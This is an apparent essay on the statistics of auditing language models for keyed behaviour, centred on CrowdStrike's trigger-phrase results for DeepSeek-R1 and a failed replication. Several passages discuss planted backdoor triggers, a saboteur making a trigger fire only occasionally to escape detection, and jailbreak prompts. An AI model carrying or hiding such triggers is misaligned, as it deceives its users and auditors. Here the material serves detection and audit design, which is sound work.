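In a minimum-effect test, the null hypothesis is that the difference is no larger than the limit, δ, rather than that there is no difference. The tester subtracts δ from the measured difference, divides by the standard error and looks up a one-sided p-value. For Tibet, with δ at 3 points and the standard error of 3.7 assumed earlier for the paired analysis, the result is (8.2 − 3)/3.7, or 1.4, which gives a p-value of 0.08. Even without a correction for the other 119 wordings, the data don't establish an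 increase of more than 3 points. The measured difference would have had to be at least 9.1 points to do so.

An equivalence test works in the other direction, to show that an effect is too small to matter. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests:

1. Test whether the difference is significantly above −δ.
2. Test whether it is significantly below +δ.
3. Declare the conditions equivalent only if both tests succeed.

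With a 5% threshold for each test, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90% interval lies between −δ and +δ.

*SecDrift*'s matched prompts had a p-value of 0.76, which does not show that industry terms have no effect. If the programs are treated as independent, the 90% interval for the difference from the baseline is −4.7 to +3.1 points. The two conditions therefore count as equivalent if the limit is 5 points, but not if it is 3. The programs come from only nine tasks, so the true interval is probably wider.

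A detectable difference can still be too small to matter. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of two models on a five-point scale and treated differences within 0.25 points as too small to matter. The 90% interval for the difference was 0.002 to 0.229, which just excluded zero but fell within that limit.

Researchers disagree about whether to fix δ. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), with more than 11,000 paired trials, reports the smallest limit its data would pass, so nobody has to pick one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also reports such limits, but warns that they only exclude effects above a certain size. Calling two conditions equivalent requires a limit chosen for its practical importance before seeing the data. The warning seems right, because every dataset passes at some limit, even if that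 limit is too large to be useful. Both kinds of report are much better than "not significant" alone.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect"

A test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because it had too few answers. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) measured a non-significant effect of 0.009 with a design that could reliably detect only effects of about 0.033 or more. The paper estimates that detecting an effect that small would take 10 to 15 times as many observations, and it reports that its result fits a small effect at least as well as no effect.

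The security results of Gupta and colleagues are a harder case because their abstract reports no systematic pattern of vulnerabilities by persona. For Gemini, the scanner flagged 40 issues in about 20,000 programs, or roughly two per persona. They acknowledge in the body of the paper that this is too few for a meaningful comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a persona that doubled the rate from 0.2% to 0.4%, they would have needed about 11,700 programs per persona, and they had 1,055.

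CrowdStrike's design couldn't have shown that any wording's rate was within 2 or 3 points of the baseline. Even if a wording had produced exactly the baseline rate, the standard error of 3.7 points would give a 90% interval for the difference of −6.1 to +6.1 points. If there is truly no difference and answers are independent, an equivalence test with a limit of 3 points needs about 2,900 answers per condition to have an 80% chance of passing. With a limit of 2 points, it needs about 6,600.

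*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) turns this into a rule for auditing claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. If the sample was too small for an equivalence test at 2 points, the paper labels the claim "underpowered for its own assertion" but does not call it false. The same label would fit many claims that a model treats all users alike.

### How many answers a test needs

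Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when it exists. Testers often aim for 80%. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers needed in each condition is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ depends on the significance threshold and is 1.96 for a two-sided threshold of 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the power and is 0.84 for 80%. For rates of 19% and 27.2%, the formula gives

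n = 7.85 × (0.154 + 0.198) / 0.082² ≈ 410

A shortcut using Cohen's h gives nearly the same sample size. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that detecting an h of 0.20 requires about 393 answers per group.

A Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons raises z₁ to 3.53 and the required n to about 1,000. With n = 250, CrowdStrike's chance of detecting a true effect of 8.2 points was about 60% at the 5% threshold and 9% at the corrected threshold.

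| Rate rises from 19% to | Answers per condition at 5% | At 0.05/120 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 2,840 | 6,910 |
| 24% | 1,060 | 2,570 |
| 27.2% | 410 | 1,000 |
| 39% | 77 | 187 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many answers, while correcting for 120 comparisons takes only 2.4 times as many. A tester looking for small effects therefore gains more from pooling wordings or adding tasks than from cutting the number of comparisons from 120 to 60.

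Draws on the same task aren't independent, so it is safer to plan the sample size by number of tasks. If the effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points and ρ is 0.6, as assumed earlier, detecting an average effect of 8.2 points takes about 80 tasks with five draws each at the 5% threshold, and about 194 at the corrected threshold. Even with unlimited draws, the corrected test would need about 114 tasks, so on these assumptions CrowdStrike's 50 tasks could not have given it 80% power.

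When the design is already fixed, a tester can reverse the calculation to find the minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect the test would detect with 80% power. At the 5% threshold, this is 2.8 times the standard error, or 10.4 points for a single CrowdStrike wording. With the correction, it is 16.2 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example by Miller in which sampling more responses per question lowered the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. It also warns that a small pilot can understate the variance, so a design that seems adequate may be underpowered.

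Large paired tests can detect much smaller differences. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that if the two versions of an application get different decisions 20% of the time, 1,600 pairs can reveal a difference of 3.1 percentage points at a significance threshold of 0.05, or 4.6 points at 0.001. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) has only 100 observations per comparison, and correcting for comparisons between all pairs of its 37 models raises the minimum detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations.

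### A shift in averages or a switch

Some keyed behaviour would be far easier to detect. If a phrase makes a model write vulnerable code every time for a task where its code is otherwise always secure, eight answers with the phrase will all be vulnerable and eight without it will all be secure. There are 12,870 ways to choose which 8 of the 16 answers are vulnerable, and only two of them put all the vulnerable answers in one group, so the p-value is 2/12,870, or 0.00016. That passes the corrected threshold of 0.0004. With only seven answers in each group, the p-value would be 0.0006, which narrowly misses the threshold.

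The results for the baseline matter as much as those for the trigger. If two of the eight baseline answers were also vulnerable, the p-value would be 0.007. CrowdStrike's Uyghur web app had severe flaws every time, but a complete web app is hard to build without flaws. Without a count for the fan club's website, the result can't show that the trigger changed the model's behavior.

Eight draws on one task also can't show whether a phrase works on other tasks. A sign test with one draw per task and condition would need 13 of 13 tasks to go from secure to vulnerable before it could show that the phrase works across tasks.

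To find a switch, a tester should therefore try as many phrases as possible with a few draws each, whereas for a small shift it is better to test a few phrases on hundreds of tasks. CrowdStrike's 121 wordings with five draws per task are better suited to finding switches, although its headline result is a small shift. On a single task, five draws are enough to notice a switch and little else. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a study of how models recommend brands, puts the power of five draws per cell at 15% to 19% even for large effects.

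An average can also hide a large effect on a few tasks. If a phrase always produced vulnerable code on one task in ten and had no effect on the others, the overall rate would rise from 19% to about 27%, almost exactly the Tibet result. Only task-level data would distinguish this from a slight decline in security across all tasks. Searching all 6,000 combinations of task and altered wording for such effects requires a stricter correction for multiple comparisons. A combination would pass if all 11 answers were vulnerable with the altered wording and none of 11 were vulnerable with the original.

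The pattern of a difference is only weak evidence of its cause. A change that appears almost every time the cue does suggests that training reinforced a response to that specific cue, as with the planted year in *Sleeper Agents* or a rule to refuse a banned topic. A small shift across many tasks fits a loose association better, and both CrowdStrike and Booz Allen describe their findings as average effects. But to avoid detection, a saboteur could train a trigger to work only occasionally, and DeepSeek-R1 refused in only 45% of Falun Gong cases, even though those refusals probably come from content rules.

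### Why the largest difference is usually exaggerated

In a test with low power, a small true effect reaches significance only when chance enlarges the estimate. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this overestimate a type M (magnitude) error and a significant result in the wrong direction a type S (sign) error. To calculate the expected exaggeration, the tester assumes a true effect size, imagines repeating the experiment many times, keeps only the significant results and divides their average size by the assumed effect size.

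The table does this for a standard error of 3.7 points, assuming that estimates follow a bell curve.

| True effect | Power at 5% | Average significant result | Power at 0.05/120 | Average significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 13% | 9.1 points | 0.3% | 14.2 points |
| 5 points | 27% | 9.5 points | 1.5% | 14.4 points |
| 8.2 points | 60% | 10.6 points | 9% | 14.8 points |

The average significant result is 7.3 points at the ordinary threshold and 13.1 at the corrected one. It hardly depends on the true difference, because only results that pass the threshold count as significant. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but exaggerates real effects more. With 80% power the exaggeration nearly disappears, and Gelman and Carlin put it at 12% on average.

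One of their examples is much like the Tibet result. A study found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter, with a p-value of 0.015 and a standard error of 3.3 points. Other research had found that sex ratios rarely differ by more than a point or two. If the true difference was 1 point, a significant result from that study would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be about eight times too large on average.

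The assumed effect must be based on evidence from outside the experiment, since the measured effect may already be exaggerated. Gelman and Carlin also warn against assuming that the true effect is the smallest one that would matter, because it may well be smaller. There is little outside evidence on identity phrases in coding prompts. Personas lowered Gemini's success rate by at most 3.6 points, and *SecDrift*'s industry prompts changed the rate of flagged code by less than 3 points, but neither test covered topics that are sensitive in China. A true Tibet effect of 3 to 5 points seems at least as plausible as one of 8.

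Lakens (2025) criticizes these calculations in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*. He calls the type S error conceptually incoherent and would rather teach researchers about critical effect sizes, the smallest differences that can reach significance in a given design. Gelman replied that he still recommends the calculations widely, although he rarely needs them in his own work because he seldom selects results by significance. The dispute makes little difference for a grid, because the critical effect sizes, which are the two bars of 7.3 and 13.1 points, also show that a significant estimate will overstate an effect of 3 points.

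Picking the largest of many measured differences exaggerates its size, even without a significance test. If none of CrowdStrike's 120 wordings had an effect and all answers were independent, the largest increase would still average about 6.4 points. If every wording raised the rate by 2 points, the largest increase would average about 8.5 points, slightly more than the published Tibet figure. Booz Allen's +130% is the largest of five models' results, so it may be exaggerated too.

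### When the behaviour never appears

Suppose a tester looks for something rarer than an ordinary flaw, such as code that secretly sends data to an outside server, and finds no cases in n answers. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the data:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

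If a behavior appears in none of n answers, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its rate at about 3/n. With 250 answers and no cases, the rate could therefore still be as high as 1.2%. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 answers without a case. If a tester wants 95% confidence in the limits for all 120 altered wordings at once, the limit for each, at 250 answers, rises from 1.2% to 3.1%.

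The rule assumes independent answers. If the behaviour always appears on certain tasks and never on others, five answers to each of 50 tasks count as only 50 observations, and up to about 6% of similar tasks could produce the behaviour even if none of those answers showed it. If five answers to one task under one wording all lack the behaviour, its rate for that task and wording could still be as high as 45%.

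Pooling answers from the whole grid can make the results look more reassuring than they are. Finding no cases in 30,250 answers would put an upper limit of 0.01% on a behaviour's average rate across that particular mix of prompts. A behaviour tied to one wording could still occur in 1% of that wording's answers and easily escape notice.

Testing a grid of phrases puts no limit on the differences that phrases outside it could produce. A grid that varied only places and organisations would have missed the year trigger in *Sleeper Agents*, however large it was. Someone planting a backdoor could choose a string of characters that no tester would think to try.

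## Replication with fresh answers, tasks and testers

The largest difference in a grid is usually exaggerated, and sometimes it is entirely due to chance. The most direct way to check for this is to run the comparison again. A repeat can show different things depending on what the tester changes.

### What each kind of repetition rules out

| What changes | Explanation it tests | Example for the Tibet result |
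|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws | Luck in sampling the answers | Five new answers to each of the same prompts |
| New tasks | An unusual set of tasks | 50 new tasks from the same ten security categories |
| Reworded trigger | Something odd about one phrase | "for a power company in Lhasa" |
| Another judge | Scoring errors that depend on the wording | A static scanner, or a judge that can't see the names |
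| Another host | Hidden prompts, filters or altered weights | The downloaded weights on the tester's own server |
| Another team | Choices the first team made without reporting them | An independent test using the published prompts |

Sampling new answers to the same tasks is the easiest way to repeat a test, but it leaves much of the uncertainty in place. If, as before, ρ is 0.6 and the effect of the Tibet wording varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 59% of the variance in the estimated effect comes from the choice of 50 tasks. New answers to those tasks would reproduce that part of the error exactly.

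*Interrupting the Loop* (2026) used a better method to test whether periodic changes of subject make a model's writing more surprising. Its early experiments each built on the results of the last, but for the final one, the researchers wrote ten new story premises, chose a new random seed and specified four comparisons before seeing any results. The main effect appeared again (p = 0.003).

Results from rewording the trigger are harder to interpret. If the model writes worse code because it associates Tibet with bad things in general, it should also write worse code for a company in Lhasa. But a model with a planted trigger might respond only to one exact string, so the original phrase could still be a trigger even if the effect disappears with new wordings. The original phrase still needs its own test on new tasks.

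A finding about a model on one host may not hold when the same model runs on another. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to several models. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but the answers from a copy of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by Amazon did not.

Even a repeat on the same host can send a different prompt, because the templates that many open models use to format requests insert today's date, often without the tester noticing. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only that date for six models on four benchmarks, with the models always choosing the most likely token. Moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of answers between right and wrong, about as many as changing the batch size did. Between two random dates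 from 2024 to 2026, the median was 6.6%, but overall accuracy changed by only about 2 points because most of the switches cancelled out. None of the 11 evaluation tools they checked keeps the date constant by default. Testers should keep it constant and record it, especially if they plan to compare individual answers.

A second team usually changes several things at once, such as the answers, tasks and testers. If it gets a different result, nobody can tell which change caused it. It is better to copy the original test as closely as possible first and then vary one thing at a time.

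### The December 2023 claim about GPT-4 Turbo

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some wondered whether it had learned from its training data that people do less work in December. The developer Rob Lynch tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo. He gave the month as either May or December in the system prompt and collected 477 answers to the same coding request for each. The May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the December answers 4,086, with a p-value below 0.0000003. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported the 5% difference but described the "winter break hypothesis" as unproven.

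The p-value makes random variation between samples an unlikely explanation, but Lynch tested only one task and one pair of months. His result doesn't show whether the model also writes less on other tasks, or whether the unusual month is December or May. He could have used the other ten months as placebos to check which month was unusual.

Later evidence suggests that those placebos matter. Zahran and colleagues found that switching between two plausible dates changed the length of an individual answer by an average of 5% to 27%, depending on the model. Some answers got longer and others shorter, so average lengths would change less, and the six models did not include GPT-4 Turbo. Still, a 5% difference between two dates on a single prompt is weak evidence of a winter break. A good replication would use dozens of tasks and all twelve months.

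### Screening the whole grid, then testing a few conditions

Repeating an entire grid on new tasks is expensive. A two-stage design spends most of the second round's answers on the conditions that looked most promising in the first:

1. Run the whole grid cheaply and rank the conditions.
2. Choose the few leading conditions to carry forward.
3. Write down the analysis, including the judge, the cut-off score, the treatment of refusals, the statistical test and the number of answers.
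4. Run those conditions and the baseline on new tasks.
5. Divide the 5% threshold by the number of conditions carried forward.

The last step makes the design efficient. The screen needs no correction, so if a tester carries forward 12 of 120 wordings, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/12, or about 0.004, instead of 0.0004.

The table compares the cost of this design with that of a single large grid, using the same assumptions about tasks as above. Both designs have about an 80% chance of detecting one wording that raises the rate of vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%.

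| Design | Tasks | Answers | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, 120 wordings and baseline | 194 | 117,370 | 80% |
| Screen, 120 wordings and baseline | 50 | 30,250 | 83% |
| Second stage, 12 wordings and baseline | 230 | 14,950 | 97% |
| Both stages together | 280 | 45,200 | 80% |

The screen succeeds if the wording with the real effect is among the 12 with the highest rates. We assume that the other wordings have no effect and treat the comparisons as independent. The two-stage design needs less than 40% as many answers but 86 more tasks, so it is a good choice when answers are the main expense, but not when experts have to write every task by hand. If the screen is too small, the real effect may miss the top 12, and the second stage cannot recover it.

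CrowdStrike's published grid is the same size as the screen in the table. If the firm retested only the Tibet control system, it could use the ordinary 5% threshold and would need about 80 tasks, as calculated earlier. With five answers per task under each of the two wordings, it would collect about 800 answers, less than 3% of the number it has already collected for DeepSeek-R1.

### Why the screening answers can't be used again

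Reusing the answers from the screen saves money but can produce many false positives. Suppose none of 120 wordings has any effect, and the tester carries forward only the one with the highest rate. If the tester compares it with the baseline on the same answers at the 5% level, the difference will be significant about 95% of the time, because the tester chose that wording for its high rate. Adding an equal number of fresh answers and pooling the two sets still gives a false positive about 40% of the time. Using the fresh answers alone gives one 5% of the time. These figures treat the 120 comparisons as independent.

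Fresh answers also give a fair estimate of the effect's size, because the tester didn't select the condition for how it did on them.

Zahran and colleagues found a similar pattern in jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They took 786 prompts that had worked on a small Llama model under one date and retried them under eight other plausible dates. Between 15% and 32% failed, depending on the date, but only 2.5% failed under all eight. They had selected these prompts for working under the first date, so the number that worked could only fall. On harmless prompts not selected this way, changing to another plausible date did not significantly change any model's refusal rate.

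### Having a language model propose the differences

The same separation works when the tester doesn't know what to look for. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a system that compares an original model with a modified one:

1. Group prompts by topic and collect answers from both models.
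2. Split the prompts in each group into two sets, keeping all answers to a prompt in the same set.
3. Show GPT-5 about 20 answers from each model, taken from the first set, and ask it to describe how the models differ.
4. Give a cheaper model that description and one answer at a time from the second set, without revealing which model wrote it. The cheaper model scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
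5. Test whether the scores separate the two models, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% to all the descriptions.

If answers to the same prompt were in both sets, the second set would partly repeat the first.

On prompts covering 135 personality traits and opinions, an average of 108 of the 135 descriptions passed for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For another Llama model, in which researchers had edited ten facts, 41 passed. None passed for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, although that model did differ on prompts that asked it to finish sentences, where 10 of 50 descriptions passed. Each description cost about 9 cents on average.

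One of the experiments closely resembled differential testing. Pope and colleagues gave the same Gemini model two versions of each prompt, one with an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a Hindu or a supporter of gun rights. They tested 36 personas four times each. In every run, at least one validated description identified the persona, even though the system used prompts about other subjects.

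A description can pass the test by helping to tell the answers apart, even if parts of it are false. The number that pass also depends on the scoring model. For the edited model, an average of 29 descriptions passed with a Qwen model as the scorer, 17 with GPT-5 nano and 14 with a Gemini model. In a test of identity phrases, the scorer could recognise the Tibet answers from the word "Tibet" unless the tester removed it.

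False alarms are much more common without a separate test. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models search for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The researchers then checked each reported pattern with 100 fresh queries. Estimated false discovery rates ranged from 40% to nearly 100% for search methods that relied on the searching model's own judgement.

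Using half the queries for the search and half to test its findings brought the rate down to around the 10% target. It also cut the number of true discoveries by an average of 36% for the same total number of queries, but without the test a user would have no way to tell the true discoveries from the false ones.

### Stopping as soon as a result is significant

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 is another way to select lucky data, because the running difference drifts up and down by chance and the tester stops at an extreme. The false positive rate is 14% with five equally spaced checks, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps checking forever is certain to get a significant result, even if there is no effect.

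Fixing the number of answers in advance solves the problem but can be wasteful when an effect is obvious. Sequential tests let the tester check after every answer. Many of them use e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the null is true. For the Tibet wording, a simple version would work like this:

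1. Start with $1.
2. Give the model a new task under both wordings. If both answers are secure or both are vulnerable, the money stays the same.
3. If only the Tibet answer is vulnerable, multiply the money by 1.5. If only the baseline answer is vulnerable, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Stop and reject the null hypothesis if the money reaches $20.

If the wording has no effect, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, so a bet multiplies the bettor's money by (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1 on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to 1/20, or 5%, however often the tester checks. In general, a threshold of 1/α limits the false positive rate to α.

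Eight disagreements in a row against Tibet would turn the dollar into $25.63 (1.5⁸) and end the test. Dividing 1 by the largest amount reached so far gives an always-valid p-value, which here is 0.039. If the tester had planned to stop at eight disagreements, a one-sided sign test would have given 1/256, or 0.004. The always-valid p-value is larger because it has to hold whenever the tester stops.

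The size of the bet also matters. Staking everything each time would double the money with every success and give the same 1/256 after eight. But *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) warns that a single result in the other direction would reduce the money to zero and destroy all the evidence. That study ran sequential tests on a grid of conditions, and tests that had not reached a decision could be extended later without raising the false positive rate. Booz Allen, which extended promising tests to reach significance, could have done so safely with such a method.

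Testers can also use e-values across a whole grid of wordings. With 120 wordings and a false discovery rate of 5%, one wording alone needs an e-value of 2,400 (120/0.05) to count as real, but if four wordings reach 600 each, all four count. Madras and colleagues used this e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg because it works however the tests are related. It also lets testers keep the screening answers, as long as they correct for all 120 wordings and not just those that looked most promising. Medical researchers have long used "combination tests" to pool results from different stages of a trial, and *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that these are formally equivalent to tests based on e-values.

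The number of queries saved depends on the size of the effect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) simulated services that secretly mixed in answers from a different model. The sequential test needed an average of 28 queries to detect a model of another size from the same family and 68 to detect a distinct model. When only the temperature differed, the test detected the change within 200 queries less than 1% of the time. It falsely flagged an honest service in 0.45% of runs.

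Zhou and colleagues simulated a model that was weak in one area of science. A tester who already knew which area to check could prove the weakness with about 15 to 25 answers. Testers who followed a fixed sampling plan often missed it, and the faulty model passed their audits. A pass therefore shows only that the search did not find a weakness.

Confidence intervals have the same problem as p-values. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the number of questions is fixed in advance. They replace it with a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value.

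A sequential test can also ignore differences too small to matter. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) adds a tolerance to a betting test that checks whether a model's behaviour has changed. With the tolerance at zero, the test detected even the least altered of the retrained models almost 80% of the time within 2,000 answers, and its false positive rate stayed below 5%. For identity phrases, a tester could set the tolerance from how much results vary among placebo prompts.

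### The failed attempt to reproduce CrowdStrike's result

Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding as part of MATS, a research training programme. They tested DeepSeek-R1 on 20 coding tasks, using two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and a control, and drew five answers for each combination. A language model judge rated the code from 1 to 5, and they counted code scoring 3 or more as vulnerable. They saw no noticeable difference between the triggers and the control.

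They then tried three other approaches:

- They replaced the five-point scale with a yes-or-no question for each task, such as whether the code was vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack through a database query.
- They tested whether the triggers made the model worse at programming in general.
- They ran the triggers and the control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark from Meta and CrowdStrike that checks code with static analysis instead of a language model.

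None of these showed a noticeable difference either.

With 100 answers per condition, the first test was too small to settle the question. If a trigger raised the rate from 19% to 27.2%, a comparison of that size would reach significance only about 28% of the time. Pairing the answers by task barely helps, because there are only 20 tasks. The test would give a non-significant result 95% of the time if there were no effect and 72% of the time if the effect were real, so this result is only 1.3 times as likely if CrowdStrike was wrong as if it was right.

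The repeat also had a much higher baseline rate, with about 85% of control answers counted as vulnerable, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's test. A commenter who read some of the answers agreed with the judge that the code was insecure, so the high rate may reflect the tasks more than faulty scoring. It leaves little room for a trigger to increase the rate further. An effect with the same odds ratio as CrowdStrike's would raise the rate from 85% to only 90%, and the test would detect it about 19% of the time. If the trigger added the full 8.2 points, the test would detect it just under half the time.

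The CyberSecEval test is better evidence. If Kroiz and Singh ran all 282 samples under each condition and the baseline was near 19%, the test's power to detect an 8.2-point effect was about 64% if the answers are treated as independent, and higher if they are paired. But static analysis can miss whole types of flaw, as it did in *SecDrift*, and the test did not use CrowdStrike's tasks. The true effect may also be smaller than the published one, and the power to detect a 4-point effect is only about 21%.

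The refusals conflict more clearly. CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong. In the programming tests, Kroiz and Singh described the user's company as based on Falun Gong and dedicated to promoting its ideology, and the model still did the work. It began to refuse only when they added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group". At a refusal rate of 45%, even ten answers in a row without a refusal would happen about once in 400 attempts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A difference in the prompts, the tasks or the host seems more probable, and it could also have affected the security results.

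Kroiz and Singh acknowledge that they have no security background and note that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design. Another team could repeat the test much more closely if it had CrowdStrike's tasks, judge prompt and cut-off score. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller effect of 4 points, that team would need about 330 tasks with five answers per task under each wording, or 3,300 answers in total.

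## Deciding when the evidence is strong enough to act

Someone choosing a coding model, or deciding whether to warn others about one, wants to know how likely it is that a reported difference is real. A p-value doesn't give that probability, because it is calculated by assuming that the condition has no effect. That probability also depends on how common real effects are among the conditions tested.

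### What share of significant results are real

Suppose a tester compares 1,000 conditions with a baseline. Ten of them change the model's behavior, and the test has 80% power to detect each one. With a 5% threshold, the tester should find about 8 of the 10 but also flag 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Only about 14% of the 58 significant results would then be real.

With a threshold of 0.0004 and power still at 80%, the tester again finds 8 real effects but expects 0.4 false alarms, so a significant result is 95% likely to be real. Maintaining that power takes about 2.4 times as many answers. With the original number of answers, power falls to 23%. The tester then finds only about two of the ten real effects, and a significant result is 85% likely to be real.

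In general,

odds that a significant result is real = (share with an effect / share without) × (power / threshold)

In the example, 10/990 × 0.8/0.05 gives odds of 0.16 to 1, which is the same 14%.

A successful independent replication again multiplies the odds that a difference is real. If the tester repeats the 58 significant comparisons with fresh answers to new tasks, about 6.4 real effects and 2.5 false alarms will be significant again, so a result that is significant both times has a 72% chance of being real. Requiring the second difference to go in the same direction as the first removes half of the remaining false alarms and raises that chance to 84%.

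The table shows the probability that a result is real, assuming 80% power in every test and counting differences in either direction.

| Share of conditions truly keyed | p < 0.05 once | p < 0.05 twice | p < 0.0004 once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 20% | 67% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 95% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% | 99.6% |

These figures assume that chance is the only source of false alarms. Suppose ten of the 990 other conditions contain a name that makes the judge grade more harshly, and the test detects this bias as often as it detects a real effect. After a replication in the same direction, 6.4 real effects, 6.4 judging errors and about 1.2 chance results remain. A surviving result is then 46% likely to be real, and further replications with the same judge cannot raise that above 50%.

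A single p-value just under 0.05 is also weaker evidence than the table suggests, because the table covers all results below 0.05, including some far below it. The crude p-value for CrowdStrike's Tibet wording was about 0.03. A p-value of exactly that size is about 4 times as likely when there is an effect that the test had 80% power to detect as when there is no effect. For any result below 0.05, the ratio is 16. If 1% of such wordings have a real effect, the Tibet result has about a 4% chance of being real. That chance is 32% if 10% of them do, and 81% if half do.

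Nobody knows what share of political phrases affect the security of code. But a tester with a full grid can estimate it from the p-values, as economists have done with employers.

### How economists decided which employers to flag

In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers invented job applications with names that suggest, for example, a Black or a white applicant, and count the replies. The method is much like differential testing, with an employer in place of the model. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2021) asked whether such experiments can identify individual jobs where the employer discriminates, as well as measure the market average. They reanalysed three earlier experiments in which most jobs received four or eight applications. For one experiment, they estimated that employers discriminated by race in 17% of jobs.

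With so few applications, even an extreme result is ambiguous. In the working-paper version, Kline and Walters (2020) considered jobs where the employer called back both of two white applicants and neither of two Black applicants. One statistical model gave a 62% probability that the employer was discriminating in such a case, while a method with fewer assumptions gave at least 85%. A regulator who required 80% would investigate under the second method but not the first.

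They also found that significance tests would work badly here. With two pairs of applications per job, testing at the 1% level would amount to investigating every job with more than a 33% probability of discriminating, and most of the investigations would be mistaken.

Five pairs per job and a threshold of 80% gave much better results. Out of 1,000 jobs, employers would discriminate in about 170. The regulator would correctly investigate about 13 of those, missing more than nine in ten, and wrongly investigate fewer than two of the other 830. Sending applications from strong Black candidates and weak white ones would raise the detection rate from about 7.5% to 10%. That design makes sense only if an earlier experiment has measured how much an applicant's quality matters, since otherwise nobody could separate the effect of quality from that of race.

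A second experiment examined whole companies rather than single jobs. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large firms. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs per firm, each in a different county, and sent four pairs of applications to each. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), a later analysis of the same experiment, explains that spreading out the jobs made it less likely that one person handled several of them. Testers use many different coding tasks for a similar reason.

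Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average. For 31 of the 108 firms, the p-value for discrimination against Black applicants was below 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce about five.

To decide which firms to flag, Kline and colleagues first estimated how many had no racial gap. The p-values of such firms should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of firms that discriminate should cluster near 0, so nearly all the high p-values come from firms with no gap. From the number of high p-values, they estimated that at most 39% of firms had no gap. They then calculated a q-value for each firm:

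q = p × 0.39 / (share of firms with a p-value at least as small)

A firm's q-value estimates the false discovery rate if one flags that firm and every firm with a smaller p-value. The firm ranked 23rd had a p-value of 0.0257, which gives a q-value of 0.0257 × 0.39 / (23/108), or 0.047. It was the last firm with a q-value below 0.05, so the researchers flagged 23 firms and expected about one of them to be a false positive. They put the chance of three or more false positives below 2%.

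The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in effect replaces 0.39, the estimated share of firms with no gap, with 1, because it allows for the possibility that no firm discriminates. Applied to the published p-values, it would flag 15 firms, and a Bonferroni correction would flag two. The number flagged also depends on other choices. Kline and colleagues flagged 20 firms when they used a more cautious estimate of 60% for the share with no gap, and only eight when they tested for racial gaps in either direction.

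For gender, 14 firms had p-values below 0.05, but only one had a q-value below 0.05. The estimated share of firms with no gender gap could be as high as 83%, so each small p-value was more likely to be a false alarm. Results from a grid of identity phrases probably resemble the gender results more than the racial ones. If nearly all the phrases have no effect, the estimated share of phrases with no effect is close to 1, and the q-value offers almost no advantage over Benjamini–Hochberg.

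### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

How probable an effect has to be before someone acts depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let P be the probability that the effect is real, C_false the cost of acting when it isn't, and C_miss the cost of failing to act when it is. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_false, and not acting has an expected cost of P × C_miss. Acting is therefore better when

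P > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

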